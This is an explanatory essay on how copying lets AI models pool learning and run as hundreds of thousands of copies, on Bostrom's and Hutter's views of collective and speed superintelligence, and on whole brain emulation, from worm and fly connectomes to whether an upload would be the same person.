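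In 2022, Hinton contrasted digital computation, which can be copied between machines, with what he called mortal computation. An analogue chip represents numbers as physical quantities such as voltages, and two chips from the same factory always differ slightly. A learning procedure can adjust the weights to suit each chip, but those weights would then work badly on any other. Hinton says such a computation "dies with the hardware". Brains have the same limitation. A person's synapse strengths suit that person's neurons and wiring, so they would be useless in another brain, even if someone could read them all out.

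A mortal system can still teach another system through distillation, in which the student trains on the teacher's answers to many questions until it gives similar answers. This is slower than copying, and the student usually doesn't learn everything the teacher has learned.

Easy copying is a feature of digital computers that other machines may not share. Hinton was interested in mortal hardware, which lacks it, because such hardware might use far less energy. If energy costs pushed AI companies towards analogue chips, they might have to give up some of the advantages of copying.

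### How copies pool what they learn

Developers usually train a large model by running many copies of it at once, each on a different portion of the training text. Each copy calculates how every weight should change to improve its predictions. Suppose four copies calculate changes of +0.02, +0.04, −0.01 and +0.03 for one weight. The training software averages these changes and adjusts the weight by +0.02 in all four copies. The copies remain identical, and each has learned from text that only the others processed.

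People have to share knowledge through language, which is much slower than copying changes to a model's weights. If a sentence conveys about a hundred bits, it would take about 80 billion sentences to convey as much data as one set of changes to a trillion weights, at one byte per weight.

This kind of pooling mostly happens during training. The weights normally stay fixed once people start using a model, so whatever a copy learns from a customer's files stays in its working memory and disappears when the session ends. Copies can still leave notes for one another, and a company can train its next model on records of their work. Averaging works best while the copies are nearly identical. If two copies trained separately for months, averaging their weights could produce a model worse than either.

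### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence:

- A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many very general domains.
- A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, whether or not it is faster than they are.

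Copying bears most directly on collective superintelligence, because copies can serve as its members. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, adds that such a system can improve by gaining members or by organising them better, and that it is especially good at work that divides into parallel parts. To qualify as a superintelligence, it would have to far exceed even existing collections of intellects, such as companies and scientific communities.

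Copying also lets a digital mind run faster, because a developer can move the same weights to a faster machine. Salamon (2011) contrasts this with biological minds, which run at a fixed rate. She considers the speedup particularly important if AI is limited by software rather than hardware. In that case, plenty of fast computers would already exist when someone wrote the right program.

Copying a digital mind can turn a rare success into a likely one if someone can check the results, even though no single copy becomes capable of a better thought. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. If 500 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or 99.3 per cent, and a proof checker can pick out the correct proof. From outside, this could look like a gain in quality. Extra attempts don't help if the theorem is completely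 beyond the model, or if nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one.

### How many copies could one company run?

A company that has just trained a model owns or rents enough hardware to run a great many copies of it. Two common rules of thumb help estimate how many. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Running the model takes about 2*N* operations per token.

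1. Training takes three times as many operations per token as running, because the computer has to make a prediction and then work out how every weight should change.
2. Hardware that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days could therefore process 45 trillion tokens in the next 90 days by running it.
3. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so the hardware could process about 5.8 million tokens a second.
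4. At 10 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for roughly 580,000 copies.

The number of copies that the training hardware can run doesn't depend on the model's size, because a model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as much hardware to train in the same period and ten times as much to run each copy.

Ten tokens a second is about seven words a second, nearly three times the pace of ordinary speech. Copies that never stopped would each work 168 hours a week, so together they would work as many hours as 2.4 million people with 40-hour weeks. With the same 5.8 million tokens a second, the company could instead run 5,800 copies at 1,000 tokens a second each, if the chips could run a single copy that quickly.

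Larger training runs could increase the number of copies further. Our World in Data reports that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If developers divided that growth evenly between parameters and training text, and still trained for 90 days, both would roughly double each year. The number of copies would also roughly double, even though each copy would be a larger model.

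The calculation leaves out a lot:

- **Memory.** It assumes that chips run a model as efficiently as they train it. When a model writes, chips can spend much of their time fetching weights and working memory instead of calculating. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by raw calculating power.
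- **Reading.** Agents read far more than they write. One kind of agent request in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* has 25,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. If every copy had to process text in that proportion, the hardware could run only about 22,000 copies, though saving earlier results avoids some of the work.
- **Speed.** The same analysis assumes that users expect at least 35 output tokens a second. At that speed, the original figure falls to about 165,000.
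- **Other hardware.** Companies own chips that they don't use for a particular training run, which would raise the number.

The answer could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but even a tenth of 580,000 is a large research staff.

The world's capacity to run agents is also growing quickly. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that it grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Two years at that rate would multiply capacity by 21. Demand may be growing even faster. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was recently doubling about once a month. A year at that pace would multiply spending by 4,096, so it can't continue for long.

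Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents could run on the chips the world will produce from 2025 to 2027. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a component in short supply, to calculate how many advanced chips could be made, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. The result was tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models of 2026. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the estimate was 1.9 billion agents.

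These figures measure hours of work, not its quality. Li and Bye warn that slow data centre construction could delay the hardware, and that there may be too little demand for so many agents.

### Do more minds or faster minds mean more intelligence?

Marcus Hutter, who had defined universal intelligence with Legg, argued in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that what a society of software minds could achieve with extra computing power depends on how the society uses it.

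| Use of the extra computing power | Effect on each mind | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up the minds and their virtual world together | None, except that the outside world seems slower | The same events, but faster |
| Add more minds | None | A larger society, perhaps with more inventions per year |
| Speed up the minds but not their surroundings | More time to think about each observation | Better decisions, probably up to a limit |

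If everything in a virtual world speeds up together, a thousand years of its history might fit into one year outside, but the events would be the same. Hutter concludes that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion.

Adding minds to a society leaves each one as limited as before. Hutter allows that the society as a whole might count as a single, more intelligent organism, since an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But he doubts that its intelligence must keep rising as it grows, and he sees no clear positive correlation between the number of individuals involved in a decision and how intelligent the outcome is.

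The case for counting speed as intelligence is strongest when a mind speeds up and its surroundings don't. A chess player with an hour for each move will usually beat an equally good player with a minute. But a faster mind gets less new information for each hour of its own thinking. A doctor who thought a hundred times faster would still have only one set of test results, and at some point further thought about them would stop helping.

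Hutter doesn't think speed explains every difference between minds. He points out that people aren't just faster than dogs, and that a dog with a thousand years to think would presumably not invent algebra. He also doubts that people are close to the best possible minds, though he says he can't rule it out. *Hutter on Singularity*, a blog post about his paper, describes him as unsure whether anything could be much more intelligent than a person, rather than just faster.

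Arguments about what machines could do depend only on performance, so it makes little difference whether we call a machine's advantage intelligence or speed. Hutter quotes a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky that relies on speed alone and doesn't require any machine to have a thought that a person couldn't. Yudkowsky supposes that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers, and that the designers are AI systems running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The periods add up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite.

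As Hutter says, the laws of physics rule out infinite speed, but manufacturing time would limit growth much sooner. If making each new generation of chips added six months, however fast the designers thought, successive doublings would take 2.5 years, 1.5 years, 1 year, then 9 months, and would never take less than six months. Speed would then at most quadruple each year, which would still be extraordinary growth.

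### Limits on what copies add

Identical copies make the same mistakes. If 101 people each have an independent 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If 101 copies all fail on the same questions, their majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time.

In most real groups, errors are partly correlated. When *n* estimates are equally accurate and their errors correlate at *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. Averaging estimates from a million copies is therefore about as accurate as averaging two independent estimates if *r* is 0.5, or ten if *r* is 0.1.

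*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two different models on one leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Copies of one model should do so at least as often. Developers can reduce these shared errors by giving copies different information and instructions, or by mixing models from several companies, but a flaw that all the models learned from the same text will remain.

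Some work can't be divided among copies because each step depends on the result of the one before. Other work has to wait for the physical world. Cells take time to grow, and a five-year drug trial takes five years however many copies are waiting for the results. Suppose one copy needs 100 days for a project, with 40 days of thinking that can be divided among copies, 20 days of thinking that can't, and 40 days of waiting for an experiment. Adding copies can shorten only the 40 days of divisible thinking, so the project still takes at least 60 days.

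| Team | Divisible thinking | Indivisible thinking | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 40 days | 20 days | 40 days | 100 days |
| 1,000 copies | 0.04 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| One copy, 100 times faster | 0.4 | 0.2 | 40 | 41 |
| 1,000 copies, each 100 times faster | 0.0004 | 0.2 | 40 | 40 |

A single fast copy does better here than a thousand ordinary ones, because speed shortens both kinds of thinking. Neither speed nor extra copies shorten the experiment itself, but a large team could run many experiments at once if it had the equipment, or choose them more carefully and need fewer. Mathematics and much of software involve little waiting for experiments, so copying should speed them up more than it speeds up biology.

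The table also leaves out the work of coordination. A team of ten has 45 pairs of members who might need to talk, a team of 1,000 has about half a million, and 580,000 copies have 168 billion. A hierarchy needs far fewer links, but details get lost as reports move up through it. Copies have some advantages over human staff, since they begin with the same knowledge and one can give another its entire working memory, but they still have to agree on who does what and combine the results.

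### What happens when developers add agents

Experiments with small teams of agents have found both large gains and large losses. Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025) describes a system in which one model divides up a research question and several others search for different parts of the answer at the same time. On Anthropic's own test, the team outperformed a single agent by 90 per cent. But the team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a single agent only about four times as many, so part of the gain may have come from the extra computing. In a related test of web research, Anthropic found that the number of tokens explained most of the differences in performance.

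Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a fairer comparison by giving single agents and teams similar token budgets. They tested 180 combinations of model, task and team structure. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 80 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse, because communication took up tokens that a single agent could have used on the problem.

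Errors multiplied much more when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results than when a coordinator checked them. Teams also tended to add little, or even do harm, on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. If that pattern holds, better models will benefit less from working with copies of themselves on any given task, and teams will be most useful on tasks still too hard for one agent.

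These teams had only a few members, so we can't infer from the results how well 580,000 copies would work together. But a company with that many copies could give each one a separate problem, as OpenAI could with its 4,000 mathematics problems, and avoid nearly all of the coordination.

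## Could a human mind be uploaded to a computer?

A developer can copy a language model in minutes because the model is already a list of numbers. A person's memories and skills depend on living tissue, and nobody has a list of numbers that captures them. Whole brain emulation, often called uploading, is a proposal to create such a list. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail and build a computer model that behaved in essentially the same way.

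Neuroscientists and engineers can find out by experiment whether such a model would work, but whether it would be the same person is a philosophical question that they can't answer that way.

### Scanning, interpreting and running a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a roadmap with three steps:

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so the images must show details of about 5 nanometres. This kind of scanning destroys the brain.
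2. **Interpretation.** Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds its synapses, and estimates properties such as the type of each cell and the strength of each connection.
3. **Simulation.** A computer uses rules for how the parts affect one another to update the whole model many times a second. The model also needs a body and surroundings, real or simulated, so that it has something to sense and act on.

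Researchers wouldn't need to understand how the brain thinks to upload a mind. Someone can copy out a novel in a language they don't speak, as long as they can tell the letters apart. Sandberg and Bostrom think a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the rules for how they interact could be enough, although researchers would need some understanding of the brain to know which details to record.

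Emulating a brain relies on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that details below some level don't affect what happens above it. Computers have this property, so a program that imitates an old games console has to track the console's bits but not the currents in its circuits. Turbulent water lacks it, because small eddies keep changing the larger ones. If the brain has scale separation at the level of synapses, for example, a model of its synapses could be faithful. If the brain has no such separation at any level, they accept that emulation is infeasible.

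### How much computing would it take?

The answer depends almost entirely on where that level is. The roadmap estimates how many operations a second it would take to emulate a human brain at each level of detail, and when a million dollars would buy enough computing power. The dates assume computers keep improving at their historical rate. The earlier date in each pair is based on trends in supercomputers, and the later one on trends in ordinary computers.

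| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Affordable from |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> | 2008–2023 |
| The firing of individual neurons | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2019–2042 |
| Voltages and ion channels within each neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2033–2068 |
| Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2044–2087 |
| Concentrations of proteins as well | 10<sup>26</sup> | 2048–2093 |
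| Every molecule | 10<sup>43</sup> | 2111–2201 |

The estimate for groups of neurons assumes 10<sup>13</sup> connections, each needing one operation 100 times a second. Tracking small molecules means updating 10<sup>18</sup> quantities 10,000 times a second, at 1,000 operations per update.

An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations a second. By that measure, one chip could run the least detailed model, a thousand could simulate the firing of every neuron, and ten million could simulate the ion channels. When Sandberg and Bostrom asked experts at a 2007 workshop how much detail an emulation would need, most answers fell between the firing of individual neurons and concentrations of small molecules, a range across which the computing power required varies by a factor of ten million.

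In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) consider memory and the links between chips the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating brains as large as a mammal's. They estimate that emulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons would take about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, which one modern chip can perform. But the emulation would also need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and a leading chip has only 288 gigabytes.

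In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom judged that computers were already powerful enough to simulate the brains of snails, ants and fruit flies. But researchers still lack most of the data that such simulations would need.

### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons by the usual count. In 1986, after 15 years of work, researchers published a connectome, or wiring map, of its nervous system, assembled from images of several worms. The map includes about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells.

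Forty years later, nobody has fully emulated the worm. The volunteer project OpenWorm began building a digital one in 2011 and has reproduced basic crawling. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm went further by connecting 136 detailed neurons to a simulated body with 96 muscles, in surroundings it could sense. It moves towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag, but it leaves out more than half of the neurons and most of what a real worm can do, such as searching for food, learning which smells to avoid, and sleeping.

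Another group trained neural networks on recordings of neural activity from 284 worms to predict how the activity would continue. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that extending this to about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. By their definition, even a perfect prediction would not be an emulation, because an emulation has to reproduce the causes of the activity as well as its pattern. They compare such a network to a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would have to invent any childhood memory the diary left out.

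### What a wiring map leaves out

The worm's connectome shows which neurons connect, but building a working model also requires knowing what each connection does. Suppose a neuron receives ten synapses from neuron A and four from neuron B, and fires when its input reaches 11 units. If every synapse contributes one unit, neither A nor B can make it fire alone. If each of B's synapses is three times as strong as each of A's, B contributes 12 units and can make it fire alone. The map would be the same in both cases, and also if B's synapses suppressed the neuron instead of exciting it. The size of a synapse in the images is only a rough guide to its strength.

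Neurons also influence one another without synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can travel between cells without a direct connection. In one experiment, researchers activated individual neurons with light and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring map, partly because of this chemical signalling. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, none of the worm simulations includes neuropeptides.

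A map of a brain's connections also records a single moment, whereas learning changes those connections. An emulation with fixed connections might remember its childhood but be unable to learn a new neighbour's name. To learn, it would need rules for how synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear.

Researchers could try to measure what is missing from a brain scan, but no one has recorded 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to tell individual cells apart. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons. For mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They suggest learning the rules that relate structure to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, then using those rules to fill the gaps in scans of larger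 brains. A scan could be enough if the rules are reliable, but not if cells that look the same in it can behave very differently.

### The fruit fly

In 2024, Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published the wiring of an entire adult fruit-fly brain in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. The current version has 139,255 neurons, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, and roughly 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, but correcting its mistakes took 33 person-years.

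In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned the map into a very simple simulation. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that every neuron had the same properties, and the strength of each connection was its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant for the whole brain. When the team activated the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding. The model also reproduced parts of the grooming circuit.

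This is good evidence that wiring alone can explain some behaviour. But feeding and grooming are largely innate, and fly brains are very similar to one another. Mineault points out that learning matters much more in the mammalian cortex, so the same shortcut may work less well there.

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video of a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to groom and starting to eat. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the simulated body activated sensory neurons in a version of Shiu's model, and every 15 milliseconds the software translated the activity of a few output neurons into commands such as "turn" or "walk faster". Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, then moved the legs. The team used only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry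 signals from a real fly's brain to its body, and chose by hand how strongly they should affect movement. The model had almost no learning or internal states such as hunger.

A few months earlier, Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team had started connecting a worm's connectome to a virtual fly body. After training, this "digital sphinx" walked too, and Brunton posted the results in response to Eon's announcement. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes other scientists who suspect that a randomly wired network could do the same. Realistic walking is therefore weak evidence that the brain model is right, because training can make up for the wrong brain. This criticism doesn't apply to Shiu's earlier result, in which no training connected the taste of sugar to feeding. Shiu, who now works at Eon, told The Transmitter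 that the virtual fly was not a full copy of a fly.

Fly maps have since become more complete. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. It includes the nerve cord, which carries signals to and from the body, and has over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. People soon posted videos of the virtual fly playing computer games, but Mineault concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". He looked at the demonstrations whose source code he could find, and most did not use the connectome for the whole path from sensation to movement. One that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single track and made little use of visual input.

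Another map from 2026 traces how the fly's nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. It suggests that many local circuits share the control of behaviour, as The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports. This raises a difficulty for scanning only a brain, and for Sandberg and Bostrom's assumption that an emulation could reproduce behaviour with a model of the brain and only some parts of the body. A person who loses the use of most of their body can still reason and remember, so the difficulty may matter more for emulating movement than for emulating thought.

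### From a cubic millimetre to a human brain

The largest dense map of part of a mouse brain, published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. This piece contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Researchers have also mapped about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, roughly a millionth of the brain. They identified about 16,000 neurons in it and had fully checked 104 of them.

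A 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust estimated the cost of mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that imaging would cost $200–300 million and keep 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Human checking would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron.

That figure may already be too high because software has improved. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the latest AI methods make so few errors that checking now costs about as much as imaging. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the total would be closer to half a billion dollars. Storage is also a problem. Detailed images of a mouse brain would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes, and images of a human brain would need more than 2,000 times as much.

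Earlier projects were too optimistic. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project later took up related goals with about €1 billion. The website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 says this work produced useful tools and data, but several original goals proved harder to reach than expected. It also says researchers now have complete insect connectomes and much richer data. This is real progress, but mostly in mapping. A complete map of a mouse brain would still leave the problems nobody has solved for the worm.

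### Does a preserved brain hold its memories?

Uploading a particular person would be pointless if the scan missed that person's memories. There is good evidence that long-term memories don't depend on continuous brain activity. In some operations, surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients still have their memories when they recover. Something in the brain's structure must preserve them, but neuroscientists don't agree on what.

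*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and people whose work had appeared at a conference on computational neuroscience. The survey had 28 questions. Of the 312 people who responded, 230 finished it.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do connections and their strengths, more than molecular details, store long-term memories? | 70.5% agreed |
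| Could someone in principle read at least one specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, including its molecules? | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| How likely is it that a well-preserved brain keeps enough information to decode some memories? | Median 41% |
| How likely is it that such a brain could yield an emulation with the original's memories? | Median 40% |
| How likely is that if researchers had also recorded the brain's activity during life? | Median 62% |

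In the survey's questions about preservation, respondents had to imagine that a brain had been fixed with chemicals and then stored at a very low temperature, and that the procedure had gone perfectly. The median answer was 41 per cent, but answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent. The median was 30 per cent among memory specialists and 50 per cent in the other group, though the difference could be due to chance.

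Respondents also estimated when emulation would arrive. The median dates for an even chance were 2045 for the roundworm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The median date for a 10 per cent chance of human emulation was 2075. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives an earlier estimate, "likely a few decades away".

The survey is a useful record of opinion, but only 12 per cent of the memory specialists and 7 per cent of the conference group responded. People interested in the subject may have been more likely to finish, although the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited this bias. Kendziorra also works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which supports the preservation of people after death. Even a perfect survey could not show that preserved brains keep their memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues suggest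 that a successful emulation could prove this. For example, if researchers trained a mouse to run a maze, an emulation built from its scanned brain should be able to follow the route.

### Would the upload be the same person?

Suppose that all of this works, and a clinic scans Maya's brain and starts an emulation that remembers her childhood, loves her friends and believes that it is Maya. Philosophers call being one and the same thing numerical identity. Two copies of a novel have the same content, but they are not numerically identical because they are two objects. The question is whether the emulation is numerically identical to Maya or is a new person with her memories.

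The emulation's testimony can't show whether Maya survived, because it would remember walking into the clinic and sincerely claim to be her either way. Proving that the emulation was conscious wouldn't show this either, since Maya's identical twin is also conscious but is a different person.

Much depends on the procedure. In his 2010 paper, Chalmers gives an argument against survival that begins with a scan that does no harm:

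1. If the clinic scans Maya and leaves her unharmed, the emulation isn't Maya, because she is still sitting in the chair.
2. Destroying her brain during the scan wouldn't change who the emulation is.
3. So if the scan destroys her brain, the emulation isn't Maya either, and she is dead.

He also gives an argument for survival that begins with gradual replacement. Each month, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Maya's brain with circuits that do the same job, while she carries on with her life.

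1. No single replacement of 1 per cent ends Maya's existence.
2. If none of the replacements does, she still exists after all of them.
3. So after 100 months, Maya has an entirely artificial brain and is still Maya.

Both arguments have a weak point. Someone can reject the claim that destroying the brain makes no difference if they think a person continues as whatever is most like them and connected to them in the right way. While Maya is in the chair, she is the best candidate, but if the scan destroys her brain, the emulation is. Oddly, this means that whether the emulation is Maya depends on what happens to something other than the emulation. The argument for survival resembles an old puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet removing enough of them does.

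Each argument also gives a reason to doubt the other. Surgeons could replace Maya's brain over 100 months, 100 days or 100 seconds, and at the fastest speeds the operation would closely resemble a destructive scan. It is hard to say at what speed she would stop surviving. Chalmers thinks gradual uploading is the safest kind and is reasonably confident that people would survive it, but he is more cautious about the other kinds.

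Branching makes the problem harder. If the clinic destroys Maya's brain and starts two emulations, one in London and one in Tokyo, they can't both be Maya. If each were numerically identical to her, they would be identical to each other, but they aren't, because one could catch a train while the other slept. Since they are equally good candidates, there is no reason to pick one over the other.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), used cases like this to argue that identity isn't what matters. He imagined surgeons transplanting each half of a person's brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with the original's memories and character. If only one half survived the operation, most people would say that the patient had survived. Parfit asked how a double success could be a failure. He concluded that people should care about psychological continuity, the overlapping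 chains of memory, intention and character that link a person to their future. A person can have this continuity with two later people but can't be identical to both.

On Parfit's view, destructive uploading could be about as good as ordinary survival, even if the emulation isn't strictly Maya. Many people find this hard to accept when the original lives on for a while. If doctors told Maya she would die on Friday but that her emulation was doing well, she might not feel that she had escaped death. Parfit thought she should be largely reassured. Her reaction shows how much people would have to give up to accept his view, but it doesn't prove him wrong, since people's feelings about death could rest on a mistaken idea of what a person is.

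The philosopher Susan Schneider is more sceptical. In *Artificial You* (2019), she argues against the popular idea that a person is a kind of program. A program is abstract, like an equation, and can exist in many places at once, while a person is a particular thing that has a location and can be injured. A defender can answer that a running program is also a particular thing, but it would have to be the same one as Maya. Schneider doubts this because objects normally persist by following a continuous path through space and time. Maya's brain stays in the clinic, and only information about it reaches the computer.

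This objection is strong against scanning, whether or not the scan destroys the brain. It is weaker against gradual replacement, in which the brain stays in place and keeps working, much as a body survives the replacement of its atoms. Schneider also worries that nobody knows whether artificial parts can support consciousness. She has suggested testing this by replacing a small part of someone's brain with a chip and asking whether any experience has disappeared. But if the chip did exactly the same job as the tissue, the person would give the same answers whether or not any had. Schneider advises people to be humble about the metaphysics before risking their lives on it.

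Gradual replacement is arguably the method most likely to preserve a person, but it is also the furthest from what researchers can do now. Current methods for mapping individual synapses across a whole brain involve slicing dead tissue.

### What superintelligence arguments take from uploading

Some arguments for superintelligence use uploading to show that human-level AI is possible. In his emulation argument, Chalmers reasons that if a computer can reproduce a human brain, it can match human intelligence. Other arguments treat uploading as a route to superintelligence, because the first emulations would be human-level minds that people could copy, speed up and set to work on AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the hope that emulations could also supply trusted human judgement while people develop more powerful AI systems.

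| What people want from uploading | What the emulation must do | Must it be the same person? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that machines can match human intelligence | Think and learn as well as people in general | No |
| A route to superintelligence | Do skilled work, faster or in many copies | No |
| Trusted judgement during the development of AI | Keep a particular person's values and character | No |
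| Personal survival | Continue a particular person's life | Yes, unless Parfit is right |

Whether an upload would be the same person as the original matters only for personal survival. If a company ran 10,000 emulations of a brilliant engineer, their chip designs would be just as good even if the engineer had died in the scanner. Doubts about identity are therefore a reason for someone to refuse uploading, but they don't affect whether uploading could lead to superintelligence.

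Progress in AI has made uploading much less important to these arguments. In 2008, emulation seemed to have a clearer path than AI, and Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that AI had no clear measure of how far it was from success. By late 2026, language models had solved open problems in mathematics, while nobody had fully emulated a worm. People no longer need to imagine an emulated brain to see that computers can do difficult intellectual work.

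Emulation is still a reason to think that no human ability is permanently out of reach for machines, but only if scale separation holds and the computing is affordable. Existing AI remains weak at some things, such as choosing which research problems are worth pursuing, whereas a faithful emulation would have every ability of the person it copied, including those that engineers have no idea how to build.

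Emulation is now an unlikely route to superintelligence. Even if human emulation arrived in 2075, the survey's date for a 10 per cent chance of it, AI would have had another half-century to improve by other means. AI is also speeding up brain research. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 for recent zebrafish projects, largely because software now traces the neurons. Advanced AI may make uploading possible before any uploaded scientists could build the first superintelligence.
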